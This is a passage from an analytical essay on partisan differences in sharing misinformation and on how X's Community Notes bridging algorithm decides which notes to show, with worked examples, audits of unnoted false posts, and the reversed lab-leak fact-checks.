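| United States | Republicans: 3.86% | Democrats: 0.43% |
| Germany | CDU/CSU: 0.18% | SPD: 0.03% |
| United Kingdom | Conservatives: 0.25% | Labour: 0.05% |

In the United States, Germany and Britain, a larger share of the right's links went to untrustworthy sites. The German and British figures rest on very few links, though, and mainstream conservatives there linked to such sites only about half as often as American Democrats did. The Republicans' share rose from 2.4 percent in 2016–2018 to 5.5 percent in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' stayed at 0.4 percent. The share for Germany's far-right party, the AfD, fell from 8.3 to 6.4 percent but remained higher than the Republicans'. German far-left parties also linked to such sites more often than centre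 parties did.

These comparisons are evidence against a simple version of the bias explanation, that professional raters mark down whatever conservatives read. Such raters should have found a wide gap in Germany and Britain too. But NewsGuard's staff are the kind of professional judges critics distrust, and they could be fair to German conservatives and still be unfair to some American websites. Lasser and colleagues found a similar rise among Republicans when they repeated the analysis with an independent list of untrustworthy sites, but they had compiled that list from academic and fact-checking sources.

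The studies that replaced professional fact-checkers with other judges looked at social media users in general, while the studies of politicians kept the professionals. We therefore can't tell from either kind how many of PolitiFact's extra false ratings for Republicans a neutral newsroom would also have given. Together, though, the studies make it hard to believe that it would have given none of them.

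Mosleh and his colleagues found the same link between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, which included survey experiments and covered 16 countries. Conservatives across cultures also shared more plainly false claims about COVID-19. On X, the correction of posts looks more evenly split between left and right in Japan and France than in the United States. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, right-leaning accounts wrote 58 percent of the surviving posts with proposed notes in the United States, 54 percent in Japan and 53 percent in France. Volunteers propose the notes, so these percentages depend on which posts they choose to flag as well as on what people post.

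How extreme people's politics are may matter as well as which side they are on. *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation* (Rao, Morstatter and Lerman, 2022) examined more than 260 million tweets about COVID-19 from January through July 2020. Users who shared more conservative sites also shared less reliable ones, but the correlation was only about 0.2, so differences in conservatism accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in source reliability. Very liberal users also shared less reliable information than moderate liberals did. Hardliners on both sides tended to share less reliable material than they saw, and liberal hardliners did so more actively.

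### Sharing more falsehoods without judging worse

Republicans could share more false content without being more gullible if more of the false stories in circulation are written to please them. The social scientist Bernhard Clemm von Hohenberg designed an experiment that can partly separate the effect of gullibility from the effect of supply.

He argued that earlier experiments showed people a handful of headlines, and that the choice of headlines could decide the result. He reanalysed a well-known study in which Clinton supporters were better than Trump supporters at telling 24 true and false headlines apart. In each of 500 trials, he dropped eight of the headlines at random, and Democrats were significantly better in only 49 percent of the trials.

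For the experiment in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, Clemm von Hohenberg (2023) tried to draw a representative sample of the news. He drew 40 items at random from about 775,000 articles collected by Google News and 40 from 710 items that the fact-checkers Snopes, PolitiFact and Truth or Fiction had labelled true or false. Of these 80 items, 49 were true and 31 were false, and the false ones leaned conservative more often. He then asked 1,393 Americans to rate the accuracy of eight items each on a scale from 0 to 6.

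With this supply of news, conservatives were somewhat worse at telling true from false. People who called themselves extremely liberal rated true items an average of 1.13 points above false ones, compared with 0.6 points for people who called themselves extremely conservative. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to believe a story because it suited their politics. Both differences tended to disappear when Clemm von Hohenberg looked at subsets in which false stories suited both sides equally.

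Liberals and conservatives judged about equally well when equally tempted to err, and conservatives did modestly worse when the temptations were closer to those people actually meet. In a simulation where people mostly read news that suited them, conservatives met 25 false items on average and liberals about 14. That difference could lead conservatives to share more false items even if neither side were more careless.

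However, the tilt in this supply comes largely from the fact-checkers' archives, and Clemm von Hohenberg acknowledged that how fact-checkers select claims is "somewhat of a black box". If they seek out right-wing falsehoods, his sample has the same bias, which would make conservatives look worse. His experiment is good evidence that people's accuracy depends on the mix of stories they see, but weak evidence of the actual mix. The notes on X are better evidence of that, because volunteers, not fact-checkers, chose the posts.

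## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Volunteers choose which posts on X to annotate, but an algorithm decides which of their notes the public sees. Renault and colleagues rely on that algorithm to filter out partisan complaints when they compare the parties, and anyone who used the notes as ground truth for an AI system would also rely on it.

### From ratings to a score

A contributor writes a short note on a post. Other contributors rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 and 0. Since late 2025 AI accounts have also written notes, which people rate in the same way, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* by the R Street Institute, a think tank.

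Twitter, as X was then called, launched the system in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be favourable, so a large enough group of like-minded raters could get almost any note shown. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues built a replacement for this rule as Twitter employees and described it in the founding study, *Birdwatch* (2022). The new method uses bridging, which means selecting content that gets good ratings from people who usually disagree.

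The new algorithm predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating across the whole system, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, since some people call nearly everything helpful, and iₙ is the note's general appeal. The last term multiplies the rater's position on an axis, fᵤ, by the note's position on the same axis, fₙ. It raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

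According to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), the algorithm learns whichever viewpoints best explain the differences in how people rate notes. It is not given anyone's party affiliation, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the resulting axis closely follows party in the United States.

Film and shopping sites use the position term in similar formulas to recommend what people with similar tastes enjoyed. Community Notes uses it to account for partisan support, then scores the note on its remaining appeal.

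To find all these numbers, the algorithm looks for the values that make the following total as small as possible across the ratings it has:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part penalises bad predictions. The rest penalises large values, which keeps a handful of ratings from having too much effect on the model. The penalty on appeal is five times the penalty on position, so when either could explain a note's good ratings, the model mostly attributes them to position. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty on appeal higher because they thought publishing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

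A note gets Helpful status if its appeal is at least 0.40 and Not Helpful status if its appeal is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between stay at "Needs More Ratings", and the public can't see them. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), which reran X's published code, gives the same penalties and thresholds.

### A worked example

Ignoring the penalties for now, suppose the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and every rater sits at either +1 or −1 on the axis.

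If everyone rates a note 1, its appeal and position must satisfy 0.5 + appeal + position = 1 for raters at +1 and 0.5 + appeal − position = 1 for raters at −1. The only solution is an appeal of 0.5 and a position of 0.

Now suppose the raters at +1 all rate a note 1 and the raters at −1 all rate it 0. The second equation becomes 0.5 + appeal − position = 0, so the appeal is 0 and the position is 0.5. The number of raters on each side doesn't appear in the equations, so if seven of the note's ten raters sit at +1, its appeal is still 0 even though 70 percent of all its raters liked it.

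| Invented note | Helpful ratings at +1 | Helpful ratings at −1 | Share Helpful | Appeal | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone likes it | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| One side likes it | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| One side likes it and few others vote | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nearly everyone likes it | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 90% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Hardly anyone likes it | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | −0.3 | 0 |

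In this simplified setting, a note's appeal is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.5. Two of the notes have 90 percent approval, and the old 84 percent rule would have published both. Under the new rule, only the note with support on both sides reaches the 0.40 threshold.

The penalties matter most when one side hasn't rated a note. Suppose ten raters at +1 all rate a note 1 and nobody at −1 has seen it. Appeal and position must add up to about 0.5, but any split between them fits the ratings equally well. Because the penalty on appeal is five times as large, the model assigns about 0.42 to position and 0.08 to appeal. The note stays hidden until people from the other side rate it.

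### Vetting the raters, and other filters

The algorithm runs this calculation twice. After the first run, it gives each note a provisional label and uses those labels to decide whose ratings count in the second. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rater needs at least ten ratings and a score of at least 0.66. The score is roughly the share of the person's ratings that matched the note's eventual status, with a heavy deduction for rating an abusive note Helpful. People who also write notes must have a decent record as writers.

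A rating counts towards a person's score only if they made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first received a status. This prevents people from improving their score by copying known results. Ratings of notes that never get past "Needs More Ratings" don't count. In the pilot, the vetting removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings.

X has added other checks since then. A note's position must be less than 0.5 from zero, so a strongly one-sided note fails regardless of its appeal. The documentation for Community Notes (2025) also describes a filter for notes that raters mark as "Incorrect". If enough raters use that label when the model predicts they wouldn't, the note needs a higher score or can't appear at all. Every note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings, and X can hold it for up to three more hours if a second model predicts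 that the note will lose its status.

X also runs the calculation separately on different parts of the data. One version covers countries where the programme is well established, another covers countries where it is newer, and others cover single topics. The topic versions don't vet raters, because they use less data and vetting would remove too many ratings.

### What the score measures

The algorithm uses only a record of who rated which note and how. It does not check the post or the note's sources, and even its filter for "Incorrect" notes relies on raters' opinions.

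The same arithmetic therefore also works on questions that have no correct answer. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that applied it to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, using votes for "agree" in place of "helpful". The method identified opinions that both sides held. The project also used a simpler method that ranks each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least, but this requires knowing each person's group in advance.

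A true note can fail this test if one side rejects it. If a well-sourced note corrects a senator's false crime figure, and the senator's supporters all rate it 0 while opponents all rate it 1, its appeal is 0, the same as a baseless attack on the senator would get. A false note can also pass if both sides like it. For example, someone could "correct" a post about space travel by writing that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and many Democrats and Republicans would find that helpful.

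Wojcik and colleagues wrote that raters may reject a well-sourced note because it is badly written or sounds combative, and may approve a misleading one because it matches what they already believe. So they tested their notes in surveys of Twitter users who weren't contributors.

A survey of 15,935 people in April 2022 tested 46 notes that the algorithm had scored highly. People who saw a note were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the post's main claim than people who saw only the post, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Nearly 80 percent of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes helpful. In a separate experiment on Twitter, users who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the posts.

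An earlier survey, in December 2021, compared ways of choosing notes. Notes chosen by the bridging method reduced agreement with the post by 41 percent, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by the old 84 percent rule. Republicans rated the bridging notes about ten points more helpful than notes chosen by the simpler methods, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful. This is reasonable evidence that bridging finds notes with wider appeal. The 41 percent figure is probably too high, though, because the researchers used this survey to choose the algorithm, and the method that scores best in a survey usually does so partly by luck.

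The study called these notes "objectively informative", but it measured persuasion. The notes made people less likely to believe posts that contributors had flagged as potentially misleading. A persuasive false note on an accurate post would also have reduced belief in the post, and would have counted as a success in the survey.

### When agreement across sides is evidence of truth

Agreement between opponents can still be evidence about the facts, because when people accept a correction that embarrasses their own side, the most likely reason is often that the correction is right.

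Suppose, with invented figures, that a note corrects a Republican politician. Democratic raters approve such notes 90 percent of the time when they are true and 80 percent of the time when they are false. Republican raters approve 40 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. If half of these notes are true, a Democrat's approval raises the probability that a note is true from 50 to only 53 percent, while approval from a Republican, who is more reluctant to approve such notes, raises it to 89 percent.

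Approval from both sides raises the probability that the note is true to 90 percent, if each side makes its mistakes independently. If the note fails to win both sides, the probability falls only from 50 to 40 percent, because Republicans reject most of the true notes too. So approval from both sides can be good evidence that a note is true, but a lack of it is only weak evidence that the note is false. A developer who trained a reward model on Community Notes could make some use of the Helpful notes, but would be badly wrong to treat the hidden ones as false.

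These figures assume that the reluctant raters are much more likely to approve a true note than a false one. For that to hold, they must know something about the subject or look at the note's sources, and the two sides must make mistakes for different reasons. If both sides believe the myth about the Great Wall for the same reason, their agreement adds almost no evidence. A similar problem arises if both sides tend to approve confidently written notes.

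People also have to rate separately. Coordinated rating can distort the results, as the Columbia Journalism Review has reported.

Finally, the axis has to capture the disagreement that matters for the note. If people divide over a vaccine because some trust health agencies and others don't, agreement between Democrats and Republicans who all trust the agencies is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Whether one axis is enough

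Wojcik and colleagues placed each rater and each note on a single axis. With the small amount of data in the pilot, adding a second axis reduced the typical prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more axes as the programme grew.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether X should now add a second axis. They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. On ratings held out of the fitting, a second axis reduced the typical error by 6 percent, and a third reduced it by only another 0.3 percent. When they scrambled the ratings at random, the second axis gave no improvement, so the original improvement didn't come just from giving the model more freedom.

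They interpret the first axis as left against right. They think the second reflects trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine sit furthest out on it. To check that the second axis wasn't just sorting notes by subject, they estimated raters' positions from notes on eight other topics, then predicted how the same people would rate notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine. The second axis improved these predictions more than the first did.

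That is strong evidence that raters differ in some consistent way besides left and right. The label "institutional trust" is less certain, because the second axis in the topic test did not closely match the axis given that label in the main analysis. Andreou and Sirivianos say the test does not establish that the two axes are the same.

In the worked example, a single political axis misses one group's firm support for a vaccine note. The four raters are a Democrat and a Republican who trust health agencies, and a Democrat and a Republican who don't. The two who trust the agencies rate the note 1, and the others rate it 0. Each party is split evenly, so the note gets an appeal of 0 and a position of 0 on the political axis, which makes it look like a mediocre note that nobody feels strongly about. With a second axis for trust in health agencies, the appeal is still 0, but the note's position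 on that axis is 0.5, which records the group's support.

Andreou and Sirivianos found many real notes like this. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that divided raters least on the second axis and 11.7 percent of those that divided them most.

Adding an axis wouldn't publish the missing notes by itself, since their appeal is low in both versions. X would also have to decide how to use it. Requiring agreement on both axes would make the rule stricter, and the notes that passed would be better evidence. Accepting agreement on either axis would publish more notes about vaccines, but also notes that unite people who distrust health agencies across party lines. Andreou and Sirivianos leave the choice open. It can't be made on statistical grounds alone, because it depends on whose objections should be able to stop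 a note.

### Rewarding raters for matching the outcome

The vetting rule gives contributors an incentive to guess what others will say. In September 2022 Twitter strengthened that incentive by introducing Rating Impact, a score that rises when a person's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this pushes raters in the minority to conform. They reconstructed raters' positions from X's public data and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the smaller side of the axis fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained there moved closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched their side and how they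 rated it fell from 0.792 to 0.525. Controversial subjects also attracted relatively fewer notes afterwards.

If raters are suppressing their own judgement to follow the majority, their agreement is less independent and so less informative. But the same figures could mean that people had begun to judge notes on their merits, as the designers wanted, since either change can move a rater nearer the middle. The shift may also partly reflect events in October 2022, when Twitter began showing notes to everyone in the United States and Elon Musk bought the company. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that long-standing raters shifted more than new ones, so the arrival of different people can't be the whole explanation.

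The pressure to conform also has limits. A rating affects the rater's score only if the note ends up Helpful or Not Helpful, so people can support a divisive note without hurting their score as long as it stays at "Needs More Ratings". They can also disagree with up to a third of the clear outcomes and still pass the vetting. The rule is most likely to penalize someone who is right about a note that both sides misjudge, such as the only rater who knows that astronauts can't see the Great Wall from the Moon.

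Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how consistent their ratings are once the model has accounted for their leniency and position. Erratic raters would lose influence, but those who consistently disagree with the majority would not. In their tests, this method predicted unseen ratings better than X's did. However, a rater can be consistently wrong, so checking whether the new weights reduce the number of false notes shown would require evidence of the notes' accuracy from outside the ratings.

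## What Community Notes has and has not settled in use

Most notes that volunteers write on X never receive a status of Helpful or Not Helpful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed the 1.88 million notes that X had released by 1 March 2025, along with 135 million ratings from 1.15 million people. Of the notes that called a post misleading, 11.97 percent earned Helpful status, 2.81 percent ended as Not Helpful, and the other 85.22 percent stayed at "Needs More Ratings".

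### Which notes succeed

Notes about scams became Helpful 39 percent of the time, while notes about elections did so much less often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used keywords to find election notes in four countries, from a month before each election to a week after it, and compared them with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
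|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The last column includes the election notes, so the gap between election notes and other notes is a little wider than it looks. American election notes succeeded less than half as often as American notes in general, while election notes in the three European countries succeeded about three-quarters as often as notes there in general. Notes on posts from divisive accounts also rarely succeeded. Among posts with a proposed note, about 3 percent of Elon Musk's and less than 0.1 percent of those from Kamala Harris's campaign account had one rated Helpful.

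Twitter's staff developed and tested the algorithm in the United States, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked whether its axis reflects political divisions in other countries. They placed accounts in 13 countries on a political map based on which members of parliament the accounts follow, then tested whether an account's position predicted which side of the algorithm's axis the notes on its posts would fall. For a random pair of accounts with notes on opposite sides, the map put the two in the right order about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure ranged from 73 percent in Israel to 85 percent in Poland. The axis mostly matched the left-right divide, though in Japan and Brazil it also partly reflected attitudes to elites.

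The algorithm requires agreement across each country's main political divide, as its designers intended. As a result, it holds back notes on the issues behind that divide, whether or not the notes are accurate. X could show more of these notes by lowering the threshold or changing the penalties in the model.

### Why notes stay undecided

Some notes marked "Needs More Ratings" do have too few ratings. The median note had 26, but 16.9 percent had fewer than five, and X's model leaves those out. If that share is the same among notes that call a post misleading, roughly a fifth of the undecided ones had too few ratings to be included. Other undecided notes may have plenty of ratings from only one side, or the two sides may disagree about them. Some nearly reach the threshold for being rated helpful. In the simplified example of the algorithm, even a note that 80 percent of each side finds helpful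 misses that threshold.

Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, examined whether raters avoid notes that take work to judge. They asked 382 Americans how believable the claims were in 2,250 posts about vaccines, and how hard those claims would be to fact-check, without showing them any notes. Someone had proposed a note on each post between January 2024 and June 2025. Notes had appeared publicly on 9.3 percent of the posts that respondents thought easiest to check and on 5.0 percent of those they thought hardest.

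Volunteers wrote just as many notes on the hard claims as on the easy ones, but the notes on hard claims drew fewer ratings. The best note on a post received nearly 25 fewer ratings for the hardest claims than for the easiest. Most of the missing ratings were Helpful ones, and the number of Not Helpful ratings barely changed, so raters seem to have stayed away rather than objected.

That reading has two weak points. Two survey participants rated how hard each post was to check, and they agreed only slightly, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the real one. The notes on hard claims also linked to fewer sources, and raters more often called them incomplete, so some may have deserved less support. But Wack and colleagues had a language model fact-check all the posts, and it did not find the harder claims more likely to be true. The harder claims were also more believable,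 so raters neglect the notes people probably need most.

Effort can't explain most of the silence, though. Even among the easiest vaccine claims, more than 90 percent of posts had no visible note.

*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case of deadlock. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, the main conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automatic feed had updated one group of candidates first and Pratt's group a minute later, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. Pratt gained 21,870 votes over the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. The county's records showed this, and the Trump administration's own federal prosecutor in Los Angeles called the claim false.

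By 10 June there were 60 proposed notes on 29 of these posts, which had about 25 million views between them. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, but none of the 60 had reached Helpful status. NoteTracker, a Toronto Metropolitan University dashboard that separates notes with too few ratings from notes that divide raters, put nearly all of them in the second group. The case shows that raters can deadlock over a number that anyone can look up. DiResta wrote about this rumour because the system had failed on it, so it can't show how often this happens.

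### How raters treat the other party

Contributors have rated notes along partisan lines since the pilot, when a note still needed only a large majority. *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) found that pilot contributors tended to rate notes from their own side Helpful and notes from the other side Not Helpful. They also mostly chose to check posts by political opponents, but the notes they wrote were still accurate, according to Wack and colleagues' summary. These findings are compatible because partisans have a strong motive to look for their opponents' mistakes, and real mistakes are the easiest to document. However, a falsehood that nobody on the other side cares about may never get a note.

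Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that a fifth of raters supplied about four-fifths of the 184 million ratings up to December 2025. They estimated each rater's political leaning from their ratings of notes on Republicans' and Democrats' posts. The busiest tenth were the most partisan, with a tilt towards the Republicans. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes rated Helpful lost that status.

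That is 3 percent of the visible notes, a lot of influence for ten people out of 1.3 million. Nudo and colleagues call the system "structurally unstable", but 97 percent of the notes stayed visible. Any threshold leaves some notes close to the line, and deleting the same number of ratings at random would probably hide some of them too. The measure of raters' leaning is also rough, because someone who rated every note on its merits would probably look slightly Democratic. More of the notes concern Republicans' posts, and raters call most notes helpful.

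Bridging was supposed to make this partisanship matter less. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, a paper from November 2026, examines whether it also changed how people rate. Using data on 8,805 notes, the paper compares the eight months before the switch to bridging, at the end of February 2022, with the seven months after it. After the switch, the estimated positions of raters and notes were less sharply divided into two camps, even among people who had rated in both periods. The share of negative relationships between contributors rose from 32 to 39 percent, but those relationships followed the camps less closely.

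The researchers suggest that people rated more notes Not Helpful because this is an easy way to earn Rating Impact. But Twitter introduced that score only in the last month of their data, so it can't explain much of the change. The pilot also expanded in the same week as the switch, and the number of raters roughly doubled between the two periods.

They also tested whether the notes got better. Ten paid participants judged each of 160 notes, half from before the switch and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but in a sample this small the gap could easily be chance. The test also didn't measure how well bridging does its job of choosing which notes the public sees, because the 160 notes were drawn at random from everything contributors had written, whether or not it had become Helpful.

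### How accurate the visible notes are

A 2024 study of published notes on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation found 97 percent of them accurate, according to *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which monitors extremism and disinformation. Medical research gives checkers a firm standard for claims about vaccines. I wouldn't expect the same accuracy from notes about politicians, and none of the studies here gives a figure for them.

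Incorrect notes can reach the public while still undecided. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that wrongly disputed the origin of an MSNBC video of one of the October "No Kings" protests. People spread a screenshot of the note before raters had finished evaluating it, and accused the channel of manipulation.

Some of the notes' accuracy comes from professional fact-checkers, but researchers disagree about how much. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 3.5 percent of proposed notes cited a fact-checker's article. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*, found such citations in 3.2 percent of 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025. They also report that Borenstein and colleagues found fact-checkers cited in at least 5 percent of English notes and 7 percent of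 the Helpful ones, while Solovev and Pröllochs found that fact-checkers accounted for 3.34 percent of links in all languages.

These numbers differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Some measured the share of links and others the share of notes, and English-language notes have far more fact-checkers to cite. Stewart and colleagues counted only members of the International Fact-Checking Network as fact-checkers, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added the Duke Reporters' Lab directory. By every count, most notes rely on sources other than fact-checkers. At least a quarter cite news outlets, 17.4 percent cite other posts on X and 8.9 percent cite Wikipedia.

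In Stewart and colleagues' data, 12.7 percent of notes that cite fact-checkers became Helpful, compared with 8.1 percent of other notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found higher rates for American notes that cite fact-checkers, at 26.9 percent for right-leaning contributors and 17.6 percent for left-leaning ones. A right-leaning contributor is usually correcting someone on the left, and raters on the left may find the correction easier to accept when it cites a source they trust. But the citation may not be the reason these notes succeed more often, because fact-checkers pick claims they can document, and notes on those claims would probably do better anyway.

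### Notes that appear and then vanish

A note is often most likely to disappear on its first day in public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* tracks 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 30.2 percent later lost Helpful status and disappeared. Only about 7 percent of the 437,396 notes in the dataset became visible and stayed visible.

A note gets many new ratings once it is displayed. People who usually agree with its writer raise its score and people who usually disagree lower it, so the note can lose the agreement that got it published. In the researchers' simulations, much of this loss came from the people who usually disagree. Notes on health, on politics and on posts by influential accounts were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by left-leaning authors. That last pattern may account for part of the party imbalance in Helpful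 notes.

Losing Helpful status isn't always a failure, because a larger crowd can catch a mistake that a smaller one missed. But some new raters have been told how to vote. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was "manufactured" and asked his audience to vote down the note that corrected him. Within an hour the note had a surge of Not Helpful ratings, and it came down. Jackson Hinkle, whose posts have attracted more notes than almost anyone's, made the same kind of request 24 times in 2024, and half of those posts no longer show a note. ISD's analysts cautioned that the cause is hard to establish in each case. They also found no strong evidence of successful foreign influence operations.

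X freezes most notes' status after two weeks, which protects notes that have survived but also fixes the status of notes that lost an early vote.

### Audits of false posts

Several groups have collected posts they considered false and counted how many had a visible note. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that tracks online speech, did this before the 2024 American election. Fortune (2024) reported that accurate notes were missing from 209 of CCDH's 283 misleading posts, or 74 percent. Wack and colleagues and Stewart and colleagues both repeat this as 74 percent of accurate notes going unpublished, but the figure is the share of misleading posts without an accurate note. CCDH (2024) blamed the requirement for consensus.

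*Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a similar count that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, did before the 2026 midterms. On 19 October NewsGuard reviewed 189 posts on X that matched its database of debunked claims. A day later, 13 had a visible note. One of the other 176, up since March, presented a judge's extension of voting hours in Dallas County, Texas, as proof of fraud. Another, from a liberal user, showed a doctored image of a pro-Trump billboard.

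How NewsGuard chose the posts affects what the 93 percent means. Its staff had picked the 27 midterm falsehoods it was tracking, so the sample leans towards claims that had already spread and that professionals thought worth debunking, which are likely to be divisive. NewsGuard also looked only at posts that were still online on one particular day. People delete posts with a Helpful note about twice as often as other posts with proposed notes, so some posts with notes had probably already been deleted. Applying Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's deletion rates would raise the share with a note only from 6.9 to about 9 percent. A post can also lack a note because nobody proposed one, so disagreement among raters may account for only part of the 176.

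In the analysis that found so few notes on Instagram, Mantzarlis also looked at posts on X that AFP had fact-checked, and 20.5 percent of them had a note.

| Posts | Who chose them | Share with a visible note |
|---|---|---|
| 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election | CCDH | 26% |
| 50 widely seen false posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton | ISD | 10% |
| 50 widely seen false posts about who shot at Trump in July 2024 | ISD | just over 20% |
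| X posts that AFP's US bureau fact-checked from April 2025 | AFP | 20.5% |
| Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau fact-checked from April 2025 | AFP | 3.0% |
| 189 posts with false midterm claims, October 2026 | NewsGuard | 6.9% |

The samples differ too much to show whether X is getting better or worse, but in each one at least seven in ten posts had no note.

Notes also tend to come late. Half of those that became Helpful in early 2025 did so more than 15 hours after the original post. Slaughter and colleagues (2025, cited in Wack and colleagues) estimated that notes cut reposts by 46 percent over the next 48 hours, but that notes attached after about two days had almost no effect.

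Outsiders can see only the notes that pass on Meta's platforms, so they can't yet work out how many proposed notes fail or on which subjects. Meta publishes a page linking to about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, used the data feed behind that page to collect 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms. A language model labeled about a quarter of them American politics, and Mantzarlis agreed with 90 percent of its labels in a sample he checked. Some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta used to bar its professional fact-checkers from reviewing. Many others weren't fact-checks and added opinions or unnecessary context.

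### What silence means

Someone who thinks political facts are inherently contested could cite the 85 percent as evidence. If people who usually disagree can't settle on a note in most cases, perhaps there was no fact to settle on. Some proposed notes certainly don't deserve to be shown. De la Fuente and colleagues read the 25 proposed notes with the most votes and judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. The other 14 fell short on at least one of these criteria.

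But X had published only two of the 11 notes. The other nine stayed hidden although many people had rated them, and the claim that the 2020 election was stolen was among the false claims left without a note. ISD's analysts judged which claims were false, and a sceptic may not accept their judgement. The Los Angeles case doesn't depend on judgement in the same way, because the county had published the count.

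The better explanation for cases like these is the selection rule, which lets one side block a note for good reasons or bad ones. Scams have no party behind them, which is probably why notes about scams do so much better than notes about elections. Wack and colleagues cite simulations by Truong and colleagues (2025) in which the algorithm held back more than 40 percent of the helpful notes. That number depends on the researchers' assumptions about how real raters behave, so I treat it as a rough guide.

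In an experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues, supporters of both Biden and Trump mostly trusted the notes they saw. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the programme would lose some of that trust if it showed more notes on divisive posts. DiResta, who supports Community Notes as a complement to professional fact-checking, says the system may only show whether people who disagree can agree on a note.

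None of these studies shows how the 85 percent divides between unsound notes, notes that too few people rated, and sound notes that one side blocked. Researchers could find out by taking a random sample of undecided notes, sorting them by how many ratings they had and from which side, and checking each against the records. Without that, a missing note is very weak evidence that a question is open, and a chatbot trained to treat it as good evidence would hedge on questions that records can answer, such as whether Spencer Pratt received any votes.

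## Fact-checks that were reversed

Fact-checkers have sometimes treated an open question as settled, most famously the origin of COVID-19. PolitiFact, Facebook and The Washington Post had each dismissed some version of the idea that the virus came from a laboratory. In less than two weeks in May 2021, PolitiFact withdrew its verdict, Facebook lifted its ban on such claims and the Post corrected its story.

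### What "it came from a lab" can mean

People who say this may mean that a researcher caught a natural virus while collecting or handling samples and accidentally passed it on, that scientists modified a virus which then escaped, or that someone released a virus on purpose. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist who thought a leak deserved investigation, told PolitiFact that it could be "as simple as a researcher being infected by an animal" in a remote area and then travelling to a city.

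Evidence against one of these claims may barely change the likelihood of the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone sees a 60 percent chance that the virus spread naturally from animals, a 35 percent chance that an unmodified virus escaped from a lab, and a 5 percent chance that an engineered one did. If geneticists proved that nobody had engineered the virus, the chance of a leak would fall only from 40 percent to about 37 percent.

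### From "debunked" to "in dispute"

In February 2020 the website Natural News claimed that scientists had engineered the coronavirus, and PolitiFact's *Health misinformation site promotes conspiracy about coronavirus* (2020) rated the claim False. The same month, The Washington Post ran a news story headlined "Tom Cotton keeps repeating a coronavirus conspiracy theory that was already debunked", according to The Hill's *Washington Post issues correction on 2020 report on Tom Cotton, lab-leak theory*. Cotton, a Republican senator, had pointed out that Wuhan, where the outbreak began, had a laboratory that studied dangerous viruses.

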